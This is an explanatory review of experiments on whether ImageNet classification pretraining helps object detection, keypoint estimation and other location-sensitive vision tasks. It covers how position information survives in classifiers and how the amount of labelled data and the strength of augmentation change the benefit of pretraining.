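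Both pretrained networks reached that score, but the ImageNet network was about 0.1 points better at OKS thresholds up to 0.8, while the jigsaw network was at least 1 point better at stricter thresholds. Both beat training from scratch at every threshold. ImageNet pretraining therefore helped with fine placement here, but less than jigsaw pretraining, which is about position. The task gap may not be the whole reason, because the jigsaw network was pretrained on the same COCO photographs it later had to label, which also removed the domain gap.

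None of these papers explains why pretraining helped HRNet but not Mask R-CNN. The networks, normalization, augmentation and schedules all differ. In *AP-10K* (2021), a benchmark of animal keypoints, ImageNet pretraining again led to faster convergence and better scores than training from scratch. That dataset has many species and far fewer images than COCO, so pretraining could have helped with recognition or made up for scarce labels. Those explanations are less likely for the COCO results, which involve one category and about 150,000 labelled people.

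### More classification data, worse keypoints

A few months earlier, some of the same Facebook researchers had found another sign of a problem with location. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict the hashtags of up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. Like ImageNet pretraining, this is a classification task, but it has noisier labels and up to almost 3,000 times as many images. They fine-tuned the networks as Mask R-CNN detectors on COCO and compared them with ImageNet-pretrained ones.

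The best network pretrained on Instagram images and their hashtags scored 45.2 box AP, compared with 43.7 for the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet. The improvement was much larger in AP50 than in plain AP, which gives more weight to precise boxes. In a separate keypoint test, a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images scored 65.3 AP, lower than the 67.0 for one pretrained on ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues inferred that hashtag pretraining improves classification and may make localization worse.

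The comparison of AP with AP50 is weaker than it looks, because almost any improvement adds more points to AP50. The pretrained ResNet-50 detector from the 2018 comparison scored 61.7 AP50 and 41.1 AP. If its score rose by 3% at every threshold, with no change in the relative contributions of locating and recognizing objects, AP50 would gain 1.9 points and AP only 1.2. Mahajan and colleagues saw a much larger difference than that for some networks, but a fair test would compare the gains with this proportional baseline, not with each other.

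The keypoint result doesn't have this problem, since the score fell outright. An unsuitable learning rate is a possible explanation for the drop, though not an obvious one. Mahajan and colleagues found that Instagram weights needed learning rates roughly 4 to 10 times lower than ImageNet weights did. They searched for good rates in the detection experiments, but they don't describe the tuning of the keypoint runs in the same detail.

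Mahajan and colleagues also trained their detectors only briefly on COCO, for 180,000 updates with 8 images each, which is as many images as a 1× schedule. They did not report longer runs, so it's unclear whether the difference between Instagram and ImageNet weights would have lasted. Both networks were pretrained as classifiers, so the experiment doesn't measure how either compares with random weights. It does support the proposed mechanism, because a thousandfold increase in classification data helped recognition more than it helped placement.

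### Nineteen tasks with 1,000 labels each

COCO's metrics all mix recognition with placement. A benchmark from Google researchers includes tasks with much less recognition in them. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, compared ways of pretraining on 19 tasks, with the same ResNet-50 architecture for ImageNet pretraining and for training from scratch. They divided the tasks into three groups:

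- Seven "natural" tasks consist of classifying ordinary photographs, for example of flowers, pets or street numbers.
- Four "specialized" tasks consist of classifying satellite and medical images.
- Eight "structured" tasks are about the layout of a scene, such as the number of objects or the distance to one.

Zhai and colleagues turned every task into classification so that they could use one procedure for all of them. To predict a shape's position, for example, the network had to choose which of 16 bins along the horizontal axis contained it. The benchmark therefore includes tasks that depend on position, but none that requires a box or keypoint accurate to a few pixels.

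In the main experiment, each task had 1,000 labelled images. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, tried two learning rates and two schedules per task, and reported the median accuracy of three runs. They call this search the lightweight mode. Even the shorter schedule passed over the images more than 1,000 times, so the networks trained from scratch had plenty of training. In the heavyweight mode, they tried 100 random combinations of settings for each task, including the optimiser, weight decay, image resizing and longer schedules.

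With light tuning, ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 46 points on the natural tasks and 7.5 on the structured ones. The structured tasks vary a lot.

| Structured task | What the network predicts | Light tuning, scratch | Light tuning, pretrained | Heavy tuning, scratch | Heavy tuning, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites location | horizontal position of a drawn shape | 87.9 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
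| dSprites orientation | angle of the shape | 37.3 | 47.3 | 62.6 | 71.2 |
| CLEVR count | number of objects in a rendered scene | 38.5 | 41.8 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| CLEVR distance | depth of the nearest object | 54.8 | 52.5 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| SmallNORB azimuth | horizontal viewing angle of a toy | 20.9 | 32.6 | 22.6 | 34.2 |
| SmallNORB elevation | height angle of the camera | 36.9 | 35.8 | 79.1 | 57.8 |
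| DMLab | distance and type of object in a rendered maze | 35.8 | 42.7 | 36.9 | 53.8 |
| KITTI distance | distance to a vehicle on a real road | 36.9 | 75.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 |

The location task in dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, is the closest of these tests to a pure test of position, because the network doesn't need to identify the shape. With light tuning, training from scratch beats pretraining by almost 7 points. With heavy tuning, the pretrained network gains 8 points and that lead disappears. The ImageNet weights evidently didn't prevent the network from learning position, but they required different settings.

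The result is reversed for camera elevation. With light tuning the two networks score about the same, but with heavy tuning the one trained from scratch leads by 21 points. Zhai and colleagues concluded that even the best ImageNet features fail to capture elevation. The gap may also be partly due to chance in the search for settings. Better settings raised the from-scratch score by 42 points, so accuracy on this task depends heavily on them, and 100 random trials could easily find a good combination for one network and miss it for the other. With all 36,450 training images, the pretrained network led by 98.5 to 94.0, so it could learn elevation from enough examples.

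Pretraining gave better results under both kinds of tuning on counting, azimuth and distance to a vehicle (the KITTI task). With the full datasets and heavy tuning, the gap was about 2 points or less on six of the eight structured tasks, but pretraining led by 4.5 points on elevation and 12.6 on KITTI. Even KITTI's full dataset is small, with only 5,711 training images, while each of the other structured tasks has at least 36,000.

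### Separating the task from the images

The difference between 46 and 7.5 points is weaker support for "helps less" than it looks, because the two groups of tasks also use different kinds of images. Seven of the eight structured tasks use rendered scenes, drawn shapes or pictures of toys. The natural tasks use photographs much like ImageNet's, and some show the same kinds of things, such as dog breeds. Pretraining could help less on the structured tasks because they depend on layout or because their images look so different from ImageNet's.

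The results let us roughly separate the effect of image type from the effect of question type, because the specialized tasks involve ordinary classification of unusual images, while KITTI involves judging distance in ordinary photographs. The next table groups all 19 tasks by these two properties and gives the average gain from pretraining when each task has 1,000 labels. The number before the slash is for light tuning and the one after it is for heavy tuning.

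| Average gain from pretraining, in points | Ordinary photographs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming or classifying what is shown | 46 / 22 (7 tasks) | 16 / 9 (4 tasks) |
| Position, number, distance or angle | 38 / 10 (KITTI only) | 3 / 4 (7 tasks) |

With heavy tuning, changing the type of task roughly halves the gain in either column, and changing the type of image more than halves it in either row, so both seem to matter by similar amounts. With light tuning, the type of image matters much more than the type of task, at least for ordinary photographs, where KITTI gains almost as much as the natural tasks. Most of the difference between light and heavy tuning on KITTI comes from the network trained from scratch, which improved from 36.9 to 63.8 when Zhai and colleagues tuned it heavily.

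The exact figures are only a rough guide, because one cell contains a single task, and predicting the distance to a vehicle also requires recognising the vehicle. Gains in accuracy aren't directly comparable between cells either. One satellite task already reached 85% from scratch with light tuning, so pretraining could add at most 15 points, while one natural task started at 4%. Still, every cell shows a positive average gain, which would be unlikely if pretraining had no benefit when labels are this scarce.

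*Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (Mathis, Biasi and colleagues, 2019) separates the two factors differently, by keeping the task the same and changing the images. The researchers labelled 22 body parts in 8,114 video frames of 30 racehorses. They trained networks to locate these parts on ten of the horses, then tested them on other frames of those ten and on the remaining 20. The networks trained from scratch ran for six times as many training iterations as the pretrained ones.

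With about 1,470 training frames, the networks trained from scratch performed nearly as well as the pretrained ones on the ten familiar horses, as the 2018 results would suggest. On the unfamiliar horses, their performance levelled off early and stayed below that of the pretrained networks. Mathis and colleagues describe the advantage of pretraining there as more than twofold, although the smallest networks did not show it. They had chosen the learning-rate schedules for best performance on unfamiliar horses, so training from scratch had a good chance to succeed. With only about 160 frames, the larger networks trained from scratch also did worse than the pretrained ones on the familiar horses.

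Both tests used the same body parts and required the same precision, so the task's sensitivity to location can't explain why pretraining helped in only one of them. The tests differed in how closely their images resembled the training images. COCO's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, so the 2018 experiments could not have revealed this advantage. The finding of "no benefit" for precise location applies at most to test images that resemble the training images.

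*AVA-Bench* (2025) tests 14 visual abilities one at a time, including localization, depth estimation and spatial understanding, and matches the training and test images within each. This avoids mixing the effects of the task with those of the images, a problem with the structured tasks above. But it is designed to compare large pretrained models with one another, so it ranks kinds of pretraining and does not show how much any of them helps compared with starting from random weights.

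*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) also compares kinds of pretraining on one location-sensitive task, outlining aircraft in overhead images. With the whole network fine-tuned, ImageNet pretraining reached 82.88 mask mAP. The same network, pretrained to imitate a large self-supervised model called DINOv3, reached 84.50. ImageNet classification was therefore not the best preparation for this task, but it could still be much better than no pretraining. New comparisons tend to leave out training from scratch because it has become rare, so the older experiments remain the main evidence on the original claim.

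### How far the claim holds

It is too strong to say, as a general rule, that pretraining doesn't help with precise location. It raised HRNet's keypoint AP by about 1 point and helped much more on the horses and the road scenes. On full-COCO detection it gave no lasting benefit, but that was true on the loose metrics as well as the strict ones. The strongest direct evidence that pretraining makes placement worse is the lead in box AP75 for models trained from scratch, but that lead is small, absent from the masks and partly at odds with the overall AP.

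ImageNet pretraining probably helps less when a task depends on location. Pretraining on Instagram improved recognition more than localization, pretraining on a jigsaw task beat pretraining on ImageNet labels at the strictest keypoint thresholds, and the gains in the 19-task benchmark were smaller for position and layout even when the images were of a similar kind. None of these results is a clean test, and HRNet's slightly larger gain at the strict threshold suggests the opposite. The effect also looks modest compared with those of scarce labels and unfamiliar images, either of which can turn a tie into a large advantage for pretraining.

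A cleaner test would use one set of photographs with two sets of labels, such as each dog's breed and the position of its nose. Researchers would train the same network on each task, both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. They would use the same number of labels for each task, tune each setup separately and repeat each run several times. If pretraining helped less with finding the nose than with naming the breed, differences in the images could not explain the gap.

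## Why classification training might discard position, and what survives

He and colleagues explain the task gap by arguing that a network trained to name objects still has to learn where they are. Learning to name objects might even remove position information from the features, which would leave a detector worse prepared to locate objects precisely. Several parts of ImageNet training could have this effect, but researchers have recovered a good deal of position information from networks trained on ImageNet.

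### How a classifier could lose position

A photograph with a cat on the left has the same ImageNet label as one with the cat on the right, so training does not reward the network for scoring them differently.

Augmentation adds to this. The training program flips about half of the photographs left to right. It also takes a random crop from each one and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. In the usual PyTorch setting, the crop can be as small as 8% of the picture's area. The cat can end up almost anywhere in the crop and at almost any size, but the label stays the same.

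A ResNet-50 backbone then halves the image's width and height five times, from 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. If the cat moves by 10 pixels, most of its features stay in the same cells, and only the values in those cells can reflect the move. Detection needs finer placement than this 32-pixel spacing, because an error of 8 pixels can make a box fail at an IoU threshold of 0.75.

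The last step before the class scores is global average pooling, which replaces the 49 cells of each channel with their mean. To describe what this does, let x be an image, T a shift of the whole image, and f a function that computes features from an image.

- f is invariant to the shift if f(Tx) = f(x), so the features stay the same when the image moves.
- f is equivariant to the shift if f(Tx) = T f(x), so the features move along with the image.

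A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, which makes it equivariant except near the borders. A whole backbone is only roughly equivariant, because a 10-pixel shift in the image can't be matched exactly on an output grid with 32-pixel steps. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) describes the same property for its proposed boxes, which should move when the object moves. The paper calls this translation invariance, but it is equivariance by the definitions above.

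Suppose one channel responds to cat faces. Here is its output on a 3 by 3 grid for a cat at the top left and for the same cat at the bottom right:

```
9 0 0        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 9
```

The active cell moves with the cat, so the grid is equivariant. The mean is 9 / 9 = 1 wherever the active cell is, so the mean is invariant. A layer that receives only this mean can't recover where the cat was.

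When engineers build a detector from a pretrained classifier, they remove the pooling layer and the class scores and keep the grid of features. Pooling can therefore harm a detector only by changing what the earlier layers learn, and it's not obvious that it does. Averaging over the grid already makes the result invariant to position, so the earlier layers can stay equivariant, with features that shift when the object shifts, without making the classifier worse.

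### The dilemma in detector design

Dai, Li and colleagues (2016) argue in *R-FCN* that a classifier should ignore shifts in an object's position, while a detector has to respond to them because they change how well a candidate box fits the object. They suspected that the deeper layers of a classification network are less sensitive to these shifts.

"R-FCN: Object Detection via Region-based Fully Convolutional Networks" compares several ways of attaching a detector to a ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned on VOC. A standard Faster R-CNN, which crops the features of each candidate region before the last stage of the backbone and runs that stage separately on each crop, scored 76.4 mAP. Cropping after the last stage instead lowered the score to 68.9. Summarising each region with a single cell instead of a 7 by 7 grid lowered it further, to 61.7.

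The drop from 76.4 to 68.9 can't be attributed to position alone, because the standard version also has about ten more layers that process each region. R-FCN avoids this problem because it has no learned layers after the cropping step. For each class, it computes 49 score maps, one for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid laid over the object. One map learns to respond to the top left of a dog, another to the top centre. The detector reads each part of a candidate box from the matching map and averages the 49 results. If the box sits too far to the right, the parts don't line up with their maps and the score falls.

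The R-FCN detector reached 76.6 mAP, as good as the standard design. Training failed with only one map per class, which amounts to plain averaging inside each box. Reducing the backbone's step from 32 pixels to 16 added 2.6 points. So a network first trained as a classifier can supply the position information a detector needs, at least after fine-tuning, if the head distinguishes positions within each box and the feature grid is fine enough. Dai and colleagues used ImageNet weights throughout, so their results don't show whether starting from random weights would have worked better.

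### Locating objects from image labels alone

Fine-tuning on bounding boxes can teach a network about position, so it's hard to tell from a fine-tuned detector what the ImageNet weights contained. In *Is object localization for free?*, Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015) froze the pretrained layers and trained new ones on VOC with no boxes, only labels for which classes were in each image.

Oquab and colleagues' network computes class scores for many overlapping windows, 32 pixels apart, and takes the highest score for each class as the image's score for that class. At test time, the highest-scoring window also gives a predicted location. They counted a prediction as correct if the point fell inside a true box of that class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels, and computed average precision from these results.

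| Method | Training labels | Point location AP, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the centre of the image | classes only | 50.9 |
| Highest-scoring window | classes only | 74.5 |
| R-CNN, centre of its best box | boxes | 74.8 |

On this test, the network did as well as R-CNN, even though it was trained without bounding boxes. On COCO, where scenes are more cluttered, it scored 41.2, compared with 19.1 for guessing the centre of the image.

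The results were much worse when Oquab and colleagues tested whole bounding boxes. Using the same scores to rank candidate regions gave 11.7 mAP at an IoU of 0.5, and 43.5 even at the very loose threshold of 0.1. They attributed this partly to the network's focus on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller, and partly to their training procedure, which trained the network on images at varying sizes but did not take the highest score across those sizes.

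Good point predictions also require relatively little positional information from the features. Sliding a classifier across an image and choosing the window with the highest cat score can roughly locate a cat, even if the classifier doesn't detect where the cat is within the window. Much of this rough location information comes from the convolutional design. Predicting the bounding box, however, depends on the features near the object's edges.

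Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found a way to read locations from a classifier that uses global average pooling. Let f_k(x, y) be the value of channel k at cell (x, y), and w_k the weight that connects channel k to the class "cat". Apart from a constant factor, the cat score is

S = Σ_k w_k Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y) = Σ_(x,y) M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

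The second form only reorders the sums, but it contains M, a map of how much each cell contributes to the cat score. Zhou and colleagues call M a class activation map. In the 3 by 3 example, if the cat-face channel has a weight of 2, the map has an 18 where the cat is and zeros elsewhere. The classifier therefore computes a location map for every class, then sums its cells to get the class score.

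They drew each box around the largest connected patch of cells above 20% of the map's highest value. They tested this on ImageNet's localization task, which allows five guesses per image and requires both the right class and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Their version of GoogLeNet, trained only on class labels, had an error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a hand-made rule for choosing among looser and tighter boxes. Among networks trained with boxes, the older AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and the original GoogLeNet had 26.7%. The label-only result is much better than Oquab and colleagues' 11.7 mAP on VOC, but ImageNet photographs tend to have one large object, which makes an IoU of 0.5 easier to reach.

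Their results suggest that downsampling loses information about position. The original GoogLeNet, which has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, had a localization error of 49.3% on the validation images. With a 14 by 14 grid, the error fell to 43.0%, although the network classified slightly worse. Average pooling, however, gave better boxes than max pooling, which keeps only the highest cell and had an error of 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues argue that a mean rises with every part of the object that responds, so training encourages the network to respond to the whole object, while a maximum needs only one part. On this evidence, average pooling harms position less than the 3 by 3 example suggests.

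### Position from the borders

Absolute position is where a cell lies in the image, regardless of what the cell contains, so it differs from the location of an object. An ideal convolution has no information about absolute position because it treats every cell alike. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested whether real networks have this information.

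The experiment froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer on top of each. For every image, the layer had to output the same smooth ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. Because this target was unrelated to the image's content, the layer could succeed only if the features contained horizontal position. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted ramp and the true one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

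| Features given to the small layer | Photographs | Plain black images |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself, no backbone | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The black images rule out clues such as sky at the top and ground at the bottom. Islam and colleagues traced the signal mainly to zero padding. A 3 by 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image, and most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros. If every pixel in the image is 1, a filter that sums its nine inputs outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. The output therefore marks the border, and later layers can spread this signal inwards.

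When they removed the padding from VGG-16 but kept its weights, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that fall may have occurred because the weights had been trained with padding, so removing it probably made the features worse in other ways too. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), found that networks trained with zero padding contained more position information than those trained with other common kinds, such as reflecting the image at its border. It also found that the extra position information could help or hurt, depending on the task.

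*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that absolute position can survive even global average pooling, because networks encode it in which channels are active. Suppose one channel responds to cats near the left border and another to cats near the right. After pooling, the two channel means are (1, 0) for a cat on the left and (0, 1) for a cat on the right. The 3 by 3 example loses position only because it assumes that the same channel responds equally everywhere.

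This doesn't show that ImageNet training teaches position, because Islam and colleagues' control had no backbone at all, and a padded backbone with random weights might have passed the test as well. A detector also needs other information, because knowing that a cell is near the left border of the photograph doesn't help much in finding the left edge of a cat.

### What training on class labels costs

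A more direct test is to pretrain the same network on the same photographs with and without labels, and see which version places boxes better. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared supervised ImageNet pretraining with MoCo-v2 in *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?* MoCo-v2 is a self-supervised method that trains a network to match two altered crops of one photograph and to tell them apart from crops of other photographs. They pretrained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs with each method, then fine-tuned all its layers for detection on VOC 2007 or, with a 1× schedule, on COCO.

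| Pretraining on ImageNet photographs | VOC AP50 | VOC AP75 | COCO AP50 | COCO AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 76.8 | 48.9 | 59.1 | 41.8 |
| MoCo-v2, no labels | 76.8 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 42.0 |
| Exemplar-v2, labels used differently | 77.2 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 42.7 |

On VOC, the two main methods tie at the loose threshold, but the network pretrained on labels trails by 3.8 points at the strict one. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the detectors' most confident false alarms by cause, and poorly placed boxes made up a larger share after pretraining on labels.

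To see what information the features had lost, researchers tried to rebuild photographs from the last 7 by 7 grid of two networks, one trained with MoCo and one trained on labels. They adjusted a reconstructed image until its features matched those of the original. The MoCo reconstructions showed roughly the whole scene, with objects at the right place and size. The reconstructions from the network trained on labels were missing large regions, and what remained was mostly the parts that best distinguish one class from another. On 1,000 photographs, the average distance between the original and the reconstruction, measured by another network, was 6.43 for the network trained on labels and 5.59 for MoCo. This distance reflects lost appearance in general, so it's only indirect evidence about position, but a detector that has to find the edge of a dog probably needs information about more than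 the dog's face.

Both networks had the same backbone, with the same downsampling, and both trained on random crops, so neither downsampling nor cropping can explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained on labels using flips but no random crops. Adding crops raised AP75 on VOC from 44.5 to 47.4 and left it almost unchanged on COCO. Crops may still remove some information about position, but they evidently improve the features enough to outweigh that loss.

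Zhao and colleagues blame the pressure to give all photographs of a class similar features, whatever the pose or background. They tested this idea with Exemplar-v2, which works like MoCo-v2 but uses the labels to avoid pushing apart photographs of the same class, without pulling them together either. It did slightly better than MoCo-v2 on both datasets, which supports their idea fairly well and suggests that labels do no harm in themselves.

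Extending pretraining on labels from 90 to 800 epochs raised AP75 on VOC from 47.0 to 51.0, but AP50 only from 76.3 to 77.5. The longer training therefore made the classifier a better starting point for predicting precise boxes, whereas it should have made it a worse one if class labels steadily removed position information. Some self-supervised networks do lose dense features in long training, but classification training seems to build up the features needed for placement, though more slowly than MoCo does.

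### Gains that don't depend on position

Pretraining can also improve a detector in ways unrelated to what the network has learned about position. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) report in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn first-layer filters for edges and patches of colour. These filters are useful both for naming a dog and for finding its outline. In their experiments, transferring almost any number of layers improved results on new data, even after fine-tuning.

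Knowledge of particular objects seems to matter less. Huh and colleagues pretrained a network on the 771 ImageNet classes that don't overlap with VOC's classes, and it did nearly as well at VOC detection as one pretrained on all 1,000.

Pretrained weights also have a workable scale, which alone explains part of the benefit in some medical imaging work. More generally, starting from them can make optimisation easier. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tried to separate this kind of help from the reuse of features. They took 50,000 training images from each of several classification datasets, including photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. They cut each image into square blocks and randomly shuffled them, with block sizes ranging from the full image down to single pixels. They trained a ResNet-50 on the shuffled images, starting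 from either ImageNet weights or random ones.

Shuffling the blocks of an image destroys its layout, and when the blocks are single pixels, it also destroys edges and textures, leaving only the collection of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, pretraining's advantage in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the advantage came from reusing features. It did not shrink in the same way on the line drawings. Pretrained networks kept a large advantage in training speed throughout. Fine shuffling greatly slowed the networks trained from scratch but slowed the pretrained ones much less.

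Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from weights saved at different points in ImageNet training. Weights from about epoch 10 sped up fine-tuning about as much as later ones, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with weights up to about epoch 60. The gains in speed and final accuracy therefore have partly separate causes. This fits the 2018 results on COCO, where pretrained detectors learned faster but ended up no more accurate than those trained from scratch.

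All the experiment's target tasks were classification, so it can't show how much of a detector's gain comes from features. But it does give a reason not to assume that pretrained weights contained information about location just because pretraining improved a location-sensitive task, as with the 1-point gain in HRNet's keypoint AP.

### Is position absent, weak or unused?

Networks trained to classify ImageNet retain information about position. Oquab and colleagues located objects with a frozen ImageNet network and no bounding boxes, and Islam and colleagues read absolute position from networks that were also frozen. Within VGG-16, the correlation with horizontal position rose from 0.10 in the earliest stage to 0.66 in the last, so the network doesn't filter position out before it computes the class scores. Units in later layers draw on a larger area of the image, which probably lets the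 signal from the borders reach further.

It is fair to call rough location "present but unused." A class activation map contains the location, but the classifier sums the map over all positions because the class doesn't depend on where the object is. A detector that keeps the grid already has this information.

The extent of an object is represented more weakly, at least in the last layers. The poor boxes from image labels, the badly placed detections on VOC and the missing regions in the reconstructions are all evidence of this. Position is also easier to read out from a network trained for a location-sensitive task. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch on semantic segmentation and then froze it, its correlation with horizontal position was 0.98, compared with 0.74 for the ImageNet version.

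Weak features can still be a much better start than random ones. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a network to recognise whose face was in a photograph, a task for which it should ignore the pose of the head. They then fine-tuned it to locate five points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. Its average error was 6.3% of the distance between the eyes, compared with about 25% for a network trained from scratch and 5.8% for one pretrained with MoCo. The network trained from scratch had the same 200 epochs as the others and might have caught up somewhat with more. Even so, pretraining on a task that doesn't depend on position did not prevent the network from learning position afterwards.

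The weakness seems to matter less when the detector has more boxes to learn from. With 200 epochs of pretraining on labels, Zhao and colleagues' detector trailed MoCo by 4.4 points of AP75 when they fine-tuned on VOC 2007 alone, and by 1.9 points when they added the 2012 images, which roughly triples the data. On COCO, the gap was only 0.2 points.

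## How labelled data and augmentation change the gain

Detectors trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones on COCO when they had about 118,000 labelled photographs. Most people who build a detector have far fewer, so Kaiming He and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller subsets of COCO. They found that training from scratch still matched pretraining with 10,000 images but not with 3,500.

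With 35,000 images and the training settings for the full dataset, even the pretrained detector overfitted, so pretraining doesn't automatically prevent overfitting. The researchers therefore first searched for settings that suited the pretrained detector better. The new learning rate started at 0.04 instead of 0.02 and was divided by 50 at each drop instead of by 10. They also resized each training image at random, so that its shorter side was between 512 and 800 pixels.

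At every data size, the settings were tuned for the pretrained detector and then reused for training from scratch. This favours pretraining, as it did in the full-data experiment, so any lead for pretraining may be exaggerated.

The table gives their scores, with rough object counts based on the average number per image. The COCO rows show AP, and the PASCAL VOC row shows mAP at the loose 0.5 threshold.

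| Training images | Labelled objects | Objects per category | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 35,000 | 245,000 | 3,100 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 70,000 | 900 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 25,000 | 300 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 7,000 | 90 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, 15,000 | 35,000 | 1,700 | 82.7 | 77.6 |

Training from scratch was slower here too. With 10,000 images, the pretrained detector peaked after 60,000 iterations, while the one trained from scratch needed 220,000 to reach the same level.

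### A low training loss with a poor score

With 1,000 images, He and colleagues also compared the training loss, which measures how far the detector's outputs are from the labels on its training images. Without pretraining, the loss fell more slowly but ended just as low. On new photographs, however, the detector trained from scratch scored 3.5 AP, compared with 9.9 for the pretrained one.

A low training loss with a poor score on new images indicates that the network trained from random weights overfitted, meaning it fitted details peculiar to its training photographs. It might have learned to recognise one particular sofa, for example, instead of sofas in general. This is easy for a network with tens of millions of weights when a typical category has only about 90 examples. If the problem had been that random weights made the network hard to train, the loss would have stayed high, and more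 iterations might have helped, as they did on the full dataset. The pretrained detector fitted its 1,000 images just as closely, but it started with features that worked on a wide variety of photographs, and it evidently kept enough of those features to do better on new images.

For this size only, they also searched for settings that suited training from scratch. This raised the score from 3.5 to 5.4 and closed about 30% of the gap. Some of the 6.7-point gap at 3,500 images may therefore also come from settings that suit training from scratch poorly.

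### Why PASCAL VOC behaves like a smaller dataset

Pretraining clearly helped on VOC, even though VOC has more training images than the 10,000 from COCO on which the two detectors tied. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone reached 82.7 mAP after 18,000 iterations when it started from ImageNet weights. When trained from scratch, it reached 77.6 mAP after 144,000 iterations, and training it for even longer did not close the gap.

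He and colleagues suspect that having fewer objects and categories hurts in the same way as having fewer images. The object counts fit this idea. VOC has about 35,000 labelled objects, about as many as a set of between 3,500 and 10,000 COCO images, and that is the range in which training from scratch stopped keeping up with pretraining.

A lack of examples per category is a less likely explanation, because VOC has about twice as many per category as the 10,000 COCO images do. The total number and variety of objects probably matter more. A backbone with random weights has to learn about edges, textures and parts from whatever objects the dataset contains, and VOC's 20 categories offer less variety than COCO's 80. Removing categories from COCO while keeping the number of objects fixed would test this, but He and colleagues did not try it.

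Li and colleagues found the same difference between COCO and VOC with another method that doesn't use ImageNet. They trained the whole detector first on shrunken copies of the target images, then on full-size ones. With a tenth of COCO, this method scored 23.2 AP, compared with 22.1 for ImageNet pretraining. On VOC, it scored 72.0 mAP, compared with 79.5 for ImageNet pretraining.

However, some detectors do learn VOC well from scratch. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ScratchDet*, added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of SSD, the detector that DSOD was built on. SSD takes small images, so they could train on batches of 128, large enough for reliable statistics. They tried three learning rates with each kind of starting weights. The table gives their best scores on VOC 2007, along with the published score of the original pretrained SSD, which had no batch normalization:

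| SSD with a VGG-16 backbone | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 67.6 | 77.2 |
| Batch normalization throughout | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Pretraining seems to add almost 10 points without batch normalization, but the advantage disappears when batch normalization is used, even though the images and labels are the same. This agrees with the tie that Shen and colleagues found on VOC with their small version of DSOD, which also had batch normalization.

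Batch normalization helped Faster R-CNN less. Zhu and colleagues report that it let a VGG-16 version converge from scratch on VOC, but the detector reached only 67.2 mAP, compared with 73.2 when pretrained. The gap on VOC therefore depends on the detector as well as the data. SSD's usual training also crops images aggressively at random, which may have made up for some of the missing data, but no experiment here separates the effect of cropping from that of the detector's design.

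### Stronger augmentation

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, tested augmentation directly. They trained RetinaNet, which predicts classes and boxes at every grid cell without first proposing regions. Its backbone was EfficientNet-B7, which classifies ImageNet photographs about 8 percentage points more accurately than ResNet-50. They used four levels of augmentation:

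- Level 1 flips and crops the images and resizes them by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
- Level 2 adds AutoAugment, a set of distortions, such as colour changes and rotations, that an automatic search selected.
- Level 3 also widens the range of resizing to between 0.5 and 2.
- Level 4 keeps the wide resizing but replaces AutoAugment with RandAugment, which picks distortions at random.

Every detector was trained until its score on held-out images stopped improving. Training from scratch took 45,000 iterations at augmentation level 1 and 120,000 at level 4. The results on all of COCO were as follows.

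| Starting weights | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.2 | 41.5 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gain from pretraining | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Increasing augmentation from level 1 to level 4 raised AP by 5.1 when training from scratch and by 3.8 with pretraining. Augmentation produces more varied versions of the labelled images. This makes up for some of the same shortage of data that pretraining does, so a detector that already has ImageNet features gains less from it.

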